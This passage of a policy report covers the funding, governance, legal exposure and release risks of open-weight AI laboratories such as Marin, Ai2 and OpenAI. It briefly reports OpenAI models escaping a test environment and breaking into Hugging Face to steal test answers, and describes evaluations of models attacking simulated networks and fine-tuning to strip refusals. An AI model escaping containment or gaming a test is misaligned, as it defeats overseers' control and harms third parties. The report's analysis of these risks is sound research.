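| Marin 129B | 129 billion (16 billion) | 1 trillion | 1 × 10^23 | Loss within 1% of the forecast |
| Snowball | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Nine to fifteen months behind similar open-weight models |
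| Marin 535B | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026 |

The newest model has almost 17 times as many parameters as the 32B model but took only about twice as much compute to train. Open Athena calls its training the largest open and live run in history. That may be true by parameter count, but the Swiss team used more than twice as much compute to train Apertus.

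Huxiu reports that the run used eleven racks of 72 chips. If all of them had worked for the planned 90 days, the total would have been 1.7 million chip-hours. The actual figure was probably lower. Wojdyla says Marin could count on only 64 working chips in each rack, and the run took about eleven weeks, which makes about 1.3 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, the price the Olmo team used for H100s, this would cost $2.6 million. GB200s are much faster and rent for more, and each extra dollar per hour would add $1.3 million. Pretraining Olmo 3's 32B model cost about $2 million at the same rate and took a little less than half as many operations, which suggests a cost of just over $4 million for Marin. Neither estimate includes the salaries of ten people.

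They also don't include the weeks of testing beforehand. All 768 chips from 15 July to 5 November come to 2.1 million chip-hours, about 1.6 times the estimate for the main run. Ai2 used more than five times as many chip-hours on Olmo 3 as a whole as on its final runs. Marin looks much more efficient, but it did much of its development earlier, on Google's chips.

The ATOM Project's proposed cluster of 10,000 H100s has 13 times as many chips as Marin had, but Marin's GB200s are each roughly two and a half times as fast, so the cluster would have about five times the computing power. If it ran as efficiently as Ai2's machines did for Olmo 3, it could repeat Marin's pretraining in about nine days. A laboratory with that cluster could try several risky designs at full scale in a year, whereas Marin had to choose one safe design.

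The comparison with closed laboratories is less certain because they publish so little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. That limit is 40 times the compute of Marin's run, and some of the models may have used much less. Kaplan also says that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent progress. Marin's tenfold saving between its 32B model and Snowball shows that a small open laboratory can find such improvements too. But Marin can see very little of Anthropic's methods, even though it publishes its own where Anthropic can read them.

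## Governance: who controls the computers, the money and the release

Marin trains on chips that one foundation is paying for under a one-year grant. Ai2 lost most of the people who made Olmo while its main backer was reportedly rethinking how it gave money. Both stayed free to publish, but decisions made outside them shaped what they could do next. The founders of a hybrid institution can limit that dependence by writing rules into its charter about how it will get compute, who can stop a release, who owns the results, what outside interests its staff may have, and how hard it is to change the institution's purpose.

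### Compute: for how long, and on whose terms

Much of what outsiders know about how open projects run comes from interviews. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. The researchers started from the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, then added some community projects they knew about because these were missing from the list. The final sample includes projects from Meta, China's Ant Group, Ai2, BigScience, the National Library of Norway and Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages. Most projects had a single interviewee, and one of the study's four authors works at Hugging Face, which led two of the projects. The study is therefore useful for identifying what arrangements exist, but it can't show which of them work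 best.

Projects without enough chips of their own usually got computing time from a partner that wanted something in return. Public supercomputing centres wanted demanding jobs to test their machines. Cloud companies offered research credits, often on condition that the researchers published openly, which suits a hybrid institution well. The arrangement with supercomputing centres is harder to repeat, because a centre most needs these tests when its machine is new.

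Whoever deals with the compute supplier also gains power inside the project. In BigScience, only Hugging Face spoke to the supercomputer's administrators, and Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say. Linåker and colleagues found that donors and partners had "soft power" at single institutes such as Ai2 and AI Singapore because the institutes relied on them. The researchers don't describe a donor blocking research, so it is hard to judge how strong this influence is.

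OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft went much further. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became the laboratory's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft gave up that exclusivity in 2025, but OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025), a commitment that makes it hard for OpenAI to leave.

A hybrid institution can't avoid relying on suppliers, but it can refuse exclusive contracts and insist on a notice period for withdrawing chips that is longer than its longest training run. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model trained on chips that Google could take back at any time. That was tolerable for an experiment run mostly by one person, but it would be reckless for an eleven-week run that uses a year's budget.

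### Could an endowment pay for it?

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, proposes a research institute independent of its donors. Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. AI companies and foundations would irrevocably give $250 million, and the income, about $12 million a year, would support some fourteen resident scholars indefinitely. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. The trustees' appointments would be staggered so that nobody could replace them all at once, and the conflict-of-interest rules would be public.

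He based this design on how other institutes lost their independence or closed. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body with a budget of $10 million, got a new name and a different mission less than two years after it began. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although it could still attract money. The institute blamed friction with the university's administration, while some accounts also mention controversies about its director. Meta gave its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on its platforms, an irrevocable trust of $280 million. Wallsten counts this as real structural separation but warns that any body with a single funder has a single point of failure.

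Wallsten's institute would study companies, governments and their incentives, and he says it needs no computing cluster. A hybrid institution does need one, so it needs far more money. An income of $12 million wouldn't have covered the computing for Olmo 3 and its experiments, let alone the $175 million a year needed to rent The ATOM Project's 10,000 chips. At Wallsten's rate of spending, slightly under 5% of the fund each year, paying that rent would take an endowment of about $3.6 billion, more than the total held by the foundation that backs Ai2.

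The cost of staying near the frontier also rises much faster than an endowment can grow. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the most expensive training run would cost about thirteen times as much in 2028 as in 2025. A permanent endowment might keep up with inflation, but it would cover a smaller share of the cost of a frontier model each year.

One answer is to spend the endowment down instead of making it last forever. If trustees spent $250 million over five years, they could rent about 2,850 chips throughout, assuming none of the money went to staff. That is nearly three times as many as Ai2 used at once for Olmo 3. Donors still couldn't interfere, but everyone would know from the start that the institution would have to raise money again after five years.

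It may be better to use an endowment for salaries and rent the chips, because Ai2's experience suggests that a team is harder to replace than a cluster. At $335,000 each, the figure Klyman and colleagues gave for a company research scientist, ten engineers would cost about $3.4 million a year, which an endowment of about $70 million could support. If a chip donor withdrew, the team would still have jobs and could work on smaller models while it looked for another donor.

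Finding donors is another difficulty. Wallsten argues that AI companies would benefit from credible, independent analysis that none of them could produce alone. But they have much less reason to endow a laboratory that gives away models competing with their own. Nvidia is an exception because open models help it sell chips, which is partly why so much support for open models already comes from Nvidia and its founder's charity.

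### Who can approve, delay or refuse a release

Most decisions in a laboratory shouldn't go to a committee. A developer at EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the Pythia models, told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience was "done by committee" and that this took a lot of work and time. EleutherAI lets volunteers run many of its projects but keeps the final say over its two most widely used software libraries, because thousands of people depend on them. Releasing a model's weights deserves at least as much care, because nobody can undo it.

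OpenAI's present rules are the most detailed example of a nonprofit committee with power over releases. The rules come from conditions that two state attorneys general set in October 2025 for letting OpenAI restructure its business. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on the board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

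The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony, which is evidence against the group's general view that the nonprofit's oversight is weak.

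The group's other evidence is more worrying. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

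A vote on release would not have prevented that attack, because the harm happened during testing. The committee's formal authority covers how OpenAI develops models, but a few part-time directors can't follow daily experiments without help. A hybrid's release committee would need at least one paid investigator, access to internal incident reports, and the power to stop a test.

The committee would also need an incentive to approve releases. If its members can only refuse a release, they will be blamed for bad releases but get no credit for the research that good ones make possible. The charter could require the committee to publish its reasons for any refusal and reconsider after, say, six months. Otherwise a temporary delay could become a permanent policy of keeping models closed.

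### A staged release, and who would run it

In July 2026 the company Thinking Machines Lab described how it had tested two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and how it might release more dangerous ones. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

The company first ran its own tests. Some measured the models' knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or of hacking, and their ability to use it in realistic tasks. Four outside organisations then ran further tests. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangers involving weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

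Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, as a malicious user could, and reran the tests on dangerous knowledge. These versions did no better than open-weight models that people could already download. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines proposes widening access gradually for more capable models. Most of the stages keep the weights on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor for misuse and revoke access. The proposal was written for a company with its own servers and customers, so a hybrid institution would have to divide the work differently, perhaps as follows.

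| Step | What it is for | Who could run it in a hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, including training the model to comply | Finding out the worst the model can do | A safety team that doesn't report to the people training the model |
| Outside tests | Catching what the staff missed | Independent testers, paid from a separate budget |
| Early access for defenders | Letting them repair weaknesses before attackers have the model | A cloud partner, with users vetted by the safety team |
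| Further training without a download | Building defensive tools and studying misuse | The same cloud partner, with monitoring |
| Access to the model's internals | Safety research | A university computing centre, for vetted researchers |
| Monitored public access | Seeing how people actually misuse it | The cloud partner, reporting to the safety team |
| Release of the weights | Unrestricted use and study | The release committee, with no compute donor voting |

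These steps need chips and staff that a small laboratory would rather use for research. Serving a model as large as Marin's latest to the public would take many chips, and staff to watch for abuse at night and on weekends. A cloud partner could do this, but it would then earn money for as long as the weights stayed unreleased. Thinking Machines has a similar interest, because one of the stages it recommends is letting customers train hosted models, and it sells a service called Tinker that does this.

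The procedure also leaves out the hardest part, which is deciding what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should pause a release, and how to measure whether society's defences are ready. Thinking Machines says it hasn't settled these questions. Other proposals for tiered release, such as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), also make openness depend on demonstrated safety. The Centre for Future Generations would go further for some future models, giving the weights only to verified users with approved purposes. This could work for a few hundred researchers, but one leaked copy would defeat the restriction.

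Staged release is hard to combine with open development. If a laboratory posts copies of its model throughout training, it has released most of the model before the committee meets. Even if it holds the weights back, it has published the data, the code and its solutions to every problem it met. Repeating Marin's latest run would cost roughly $4 million in computing, so refusing release after training would stop hobbyists but not a government. The committee therefore has to make its main decision before a large run begins, using forecasts from smaller models, and agree then which results would make the team stop publishing.

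This burden should be light for now. A hybrid whose models trail the best open-weight ones by nine months or more can usually show that releasing them adds little to what people can already download. The full sequence would matter if a hybrid caught up, which is the goal of The ATOM Project.

### Ownership and the right to publish

Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030, or until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level ability across most tasks) and the claim is verified, whichever comes first. It also kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Rights like these are valuable because the methods are secret. A hybrid that publishes its methods under a permissive licence cannot sell a sponsor exclusive rights to them.

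Exceptions and delays are the greater danger. A chipmaker might ask a laboratory to keep quiet about faults in new hardware, or a cloud company might want to see papers before they appear. Thirty days is enough time for a sponsor to remove its own trade secrets from a draft. The contract should not let the sponsor block a paper, and it should protect the right to publish results from failed experiments as firmly as from successful ones. Marin's account of its leaked test questions was useful partly because nobody had to approve it.

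Public funding gives institutions a reason to publish their work. The National Library of Norway releases whatever the law allows because the government pays for the work, its interviewee told Linåker and colleagues. The interviewee from OpenGPT-X, a German project that used 800,000 GPU-hours of publicly funded computing to train its model, gave the same reason. Ten organisations shared that project, so a grant agreement had to set out what each would do. AI Singapore, which belongs to a university, needs a contract for most outside contributions. Such agreements make ownership clear but discourage the casual help that open development depends on. A standard contributor agreement that anyone can accept online would suit a project like Marin better.

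### Pay, second jobs and outside interests

A hybrid has to compete for staff with companies that now pay over ten times as much as universities. OpenAI responded in 2019 by offering staff a share in future profits. This helped it hire, but also gave the people who decided what to publish a financial reason to keep things secret.

The freedom to publish can make up for some of the difference in pay. A developer at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that the academy's open-source work helps it recruit people who might otherwise go to companies. But nobody has measured how much pay researchers will give up for this freedom, and the departures from Ai2 suggest that the most experienced people also want large computers.

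Second jobs can help too. Wallsten admires the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico with a small resident faculty and a large network of scientists employed elsewhere. Professors can join a hybrid without giving up a secure post, and they bring students. But that security also makes it easy for them to leave, as Ai2 found.

OpenAI shows how hard it is to keep outside interests off a board. By September 2026, every director of its nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to control. Delaware had required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, but the board had not yet named one. Two recent appointees run businesses that are major OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

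A small field can't ban outside interests altogether, since nearly everyone who knows how to train large models has them. Such a ban would have excluded Liang from Marin because of his ties to Together AI. A better rule would require people to disclose their interests publicly and stay out of decisions those interests affect. For example, someone with a stake in a cloud company shouldn't vote on computing contracts or on when that company can start selling a new model.

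### What stops it from changing its purpose: OpenAI

OpenAI began much like a hybrid institution. Its founders registered it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit that "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. In its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed in California, OpenAI added that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly.

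The phrase "when applicable" weakened these promises by letting the directors decide when openness applied. The bylaws made the directors the only members of the organisation, and only members could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws, so nobody outside the board had a vote on what OpenAI became. The 2017 filing named three directors, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

Two years later, OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form suited it. It created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, whose investors and employees could earn a limited return. In 2024 it planned to end that control. After objections from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it kept the nonprofit in charge but removed the limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake in the company worth about $130 billion,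 and Microsoft kept one worth $135 billion.

The rule about property worked to some extent, because the foundation came out of the restructuring extremely rich. The promise of openness had no such protection, and none of the eight conditions that Delaware announced requires OpenAI to release its models. The attorneys general were defending a mission to benefit humanity, which can be consistent with secrecy.

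Musk argued in court that his early donations had created a charitable trust that OpenAI later breached. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the money came with no conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. His claims failed for that reason, according to Fortune (2026), so the case offers little guidance on whether informal promises to a donor can bind a laboratory.

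A stricter charter could have prevented much of this. It could have required OpenAI to publish its research and models by default, with narrow exceptions for safety, and required an outside body, such as a university or another charity, to approve any change to that rule. Donors could have put the same condition in writing and named someone with the right to enforce it. Wallsten's ban on donors taking money back would need an exception, or at least a rule sending the money to another open laboratory if OpenAI stopped working openly.

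However, no charter could have supplied the billions of dollars OpenAI needed. If the founders had bound themselves to openness in 2015, OpenAI might have stayed open and fallen behind, or its staff might have left to start a company. Founders of a hybrid have to accept in advance that it may one day have to choose between staying open and staying near the frontier.

### What stops it from changing its purpose: FAIR

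Meta's laboratory FAIR had no charter, but it worked much like a hybrid for about a decade because its researchers published freely and used a company's computers. Facebook, as Meta was then called, set it up in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who remained a professor at New York University. Its researchers built the first Llama and PyTorch, the software that much of the field uses to train models.

FAIR was never a separate legal entity and had no board or money of its own. As competition grew, Meta moved people and computing power to teams closer to its products. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. The following month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

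Meta broke no rule by doing this, and no internal policy would have stopped it, because executives can change those whenever they like. To prevent it, FAIR would have needed to be a separate organisation with several years of funding already paid. Meta would probably not have agreed to that, since it wanted the laboratory's people and ideas close to its business.

PyTorch has been safer because Meta handed it to the Linux Foundation in 2022, so cuts at FAIR no longer determine its future. A hybrid that relies on a company could do something similar from the start by placing its software, data and released models with an independent foundation. This wouldn't save the research team, but another team could build on its finished work.

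### European law

The EU AI Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, even free of charge. But a developer that publishes the weights and a description of the model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. It still needs a policy for respecting copyright and has to publish a summary of its training data, though a fully open laboratory already does most of this.

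Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer loses the AI Act's open-source exemption if it charges for the model or requires some commercial users to buy a separate licence. Kimi K3's licence, with its $20 million threshold, would therefore probably not qualify. The Act also exempts models built only for scientific research, but that exemption would be hard to claim for weights that anyone may download and use in a product.

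The exemption largely ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer outside Europe must also appoint a representative there. Any developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and a hybrid whose models are behind the frontier might well succeed.

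No hybrid has reached that threshold yet. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used about a quarter of that amount and Apertus about 60%. But a cluster of the size The ATOM Project wants could pass the threshold in one training run of about five weeks. The plan for a larger hybrid should therefore include money for a safety team and lawyers.

Some of these duties make little sense for open weights. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are public, and although the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The legal risk therefore falls mostly before release, which is another reason to test early.

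### The American argument over open weights

American law is less settled. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. Those companies must publish a safety framework and face penalties for breaking it. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI responded by writing a second framework, narrower than its existing one. A hybrid that makes detailed promises about its releases may later be tempted to do the same.

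The larger dispute of 2026 was over whether Washington would restrict open weights directly. In July, amid talk of a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies among the first signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. It also argues that closed models are not automatically safe, because people can break into or misuse them.

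By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI was among the later ones. Many signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on free models, so their support is not surprising. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

At that point a ban was only a possibility, and the letter had not led to any legal protection for open models. Willison thought the companies were right to worry after a federal order forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline. The government could do that because Anthropic controlled the servers. With open weights, the government would have to act before the release, perhaps while a laboratory was halfway through a training run that a donor had already paid for.

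A ban that covered only Chinese models would also hurt American hybrids. Ai2 would need a replacement for Qwen in projects like Molmo 2, and Trillium Labs would have fewer base models to choose from.

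## Harm from released models: the marginal-risk test and the record so far

The American dispute over open weights was partly a factual one, about how much harm people can do with a released model that they could not have done without it. Few people who worry about release want to ban it. In July 2026 Dario Amodei wrote, in a statement from Anthropic, that the company had never asked for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release.

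### What worries people about release

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which stops many casual users, but determined people will find a copy elsewhere.

Releasing a model's weights also makes misuse harder to detect and stop. A company that runs a closed model can notice that a customer is writing ransomware and close the account, but Moonshot cannot see what people do with Kimi K3 on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, put this lack of oversight first among the ways open weights make misuse worse. Some of them work at Z.AI, the Chinese company that releases the GLM models, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate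 the problem. They add that the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish an update and hope that people install it.

Anyone with the weights can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says that thousands of such models already circulate. Further training on harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards too, so a business can do this by accident.

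Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which many people fear, because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases it. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

### The arguments for release

Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders check the developer's claims and attack the model as a criminal would. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns about the hacking abilities of open-weight models, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that even UK AISI has a research team that needs access to weights. However, outsiders may find a flaw after release that can no longer be fixed in every copy, and criminals can study the weights too, partly to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

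A second argument is that wide access helps defenders. Nvidia's open letter made this claim in July 2026, and an incident that month is a good example. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI was running with the models' guardrails turned off, as Willison explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in the computer scientist Andrew Ng's newsletter, guardrails then prevented closed models from helping with the defence, and an open-weight model helped instead. Willison thinks unequal access to models is making software less secure.

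The incident shows that guardrails can stop people they were not meant to stop. It is weaker evidence that companies must release weights, since they could instead give trusted defenders a less restricted version of a closed model. This approach would leave out anyone the companies didn't think to trust, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defence. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years.

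The remaining argument for open models is that they prevent power from being concentrated. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early version of this argument, warning that if governments restrict open models, the most powerful technology will belong only to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. Mozilla now compares open models to its own fight to stop one company controlling access to the web. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but mostly in the hands of authoritarian governments, which could train dangerous models in secret whatever anyone else releases. Releasing weights also spreads power only partly, because a small organisation that downloads Kimi K3 still has to find enough chips to run it.

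### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. Much of this debate in 2024 consisted of showing that an open model could do something dangerous. The paper called this the wrong test, because people could often do the same thing with a search engine or a closed model. Liang was one of its 25 authors, and others worked at Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, so many of them had an interest in openness. But their method doesn't assume that the added risk is small. It has six steps, which they applied to attackers who use AI to find flaws in software.

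1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here they range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. It was already high, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Hackers also had automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks.
3. List the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw isn't enough.
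4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one to automate the search for flaws. A closed model might not have stopped them anyway, since an attacker's request to check some code looks just like a defender's.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt. Defenders can use language models too, and have better access to their own systems.
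6. State the assumptions. The main ones were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them, and that more capable models would not greatly favour attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. When they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without consent, they found a considerable risk and few good defences. They also checked seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and judged six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study could still be right.

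### Does the 2024 answer survive?

That conclusion was fair for models like Llama 2, but the evidence at step four has changed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

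The network had no staff defending it and no alarms, so a real company with decent security would be harder to attack. The tests measured ability and do not show that any criminal has used K3 this way. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the network. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar finding from the nonprofit SaferAI, whose testers found that GLM-5.2 refused none of their offensive hacking or risky biology tasks.

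The assumption at step six that defenders would have better tools also looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, when the closed models' guardrails hindered the defenders.

How much K3 added depends heavily on the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, scored 24%. K3 was therefore a moderate step beyond what people could already download. The best closed models were far ahead, exploiting an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run arbitrary code, which K3 never did.

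However, the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary criminal cannot do. K3 may therefore add more to what criminals can use than its scores suggest. Kapoor and colleagues allow any of these comparisons as long as the analyst says which one they are using, but developers will prefer the one that makes their own release look harmless.

The same difficulty arises in biology. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two experiments in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that by August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The best models came within five points of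 OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Scoring well on a test is still far from being able to produce a weapon, but open models can no longer be treated as equivalent to internet access.

OpenAI's release probably added little risk by itself, because open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on that test. But the whole series of releases may have added a lot, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can build up in this way. If each new release raised the chance of some attack by 5% over the previous one (an invented figure), the chance would be 63% higher after ten releases, even though every developer could honestly say that its own model made little difference. A better test would also compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

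Even a good estimate of marginal risk doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't weigh the risk against the benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Beyond the Binary* found that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding.

### How far open-weight models trail

If closed models can do something dangerous today, the capability lag roughly indicates when people will be able to download a model that can do it too. Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

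This method is generous to open models. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of repeated estimates. If the open model needed the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By score alone, it was five to eight months behind.

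Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert likewise calls closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores.

Mozilla used a different method in September 2026 and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. It drew on data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete in about half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open models, it estimates that the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models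 would catch up in about eleven months. Lambert expects the best open models to fall further behind, and Mozilla's fit uses too few models to rule that out.

Even when the lag is short, the difference in ability can be large. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Hacking ability can improve even faster. Willison quotes results from a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, in which GPT-5.4 succeeded at 54 tasks and GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, succeeded at 120.

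UK AISI measured the hacking lag directly. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and on longer simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months before. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A newer estimate, published on 16 October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 now the best open-weight model. The two organisations used different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

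| Who measured it | What they compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | General benchmarks, GLM-5.2 only | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking benchmarks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

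### Why a short lag cuts both ways

A short lag between closed and open models weakens the case against any single release. Closed models could already do most of what the new model does, and another developer will probably soon release something as good. If Moonshot had kept K3 to itself, criminals might have had to wait only a few months for a substitute. Withholding models would do much more good if every leading open developer did it, but that would require agreement between companies in competing countries.

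But a short lag also leaves defenders little time. UK AISI treats the lag as a period in which people with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. At a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models with the same skills would be due in October or November. A hospital with old equipment may need years to repair flaws, although a browser company can send out a repair within days.

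In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert calls a delay of 6 to 18 months a blessing because it allows time to monitor new abilities while open models keep thriving. This is sensible if the delay is that long. Most recent measurements put it at six months or less, so people who agree with him have less reason to be comfortable about hacking than he did.

A model's price matters as well as its ability. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was noticeably worse at the attack, but a criminal could attempt it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

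### What people have actually done

The clearest record of harm from open models concerns images. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could cite several incidents in which people had used open models to make sexual images of others without their consent. In 2020, researchers had already described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that used older techniques to make over 100,000 such images of women. Open models also let people train on pictures of a particular person and share the result with others who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop, so limits on large computers would not help.

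Developers can make new image models harder to misuse. Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the FLUX models, says that extra training before release reduced the weaknesses its testers found by 77% to 98%. These are the company's own figures, and the training doesn't help with older models that people already have. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was more practical to act against versions tuned for abuse and against the sites that spread the images.

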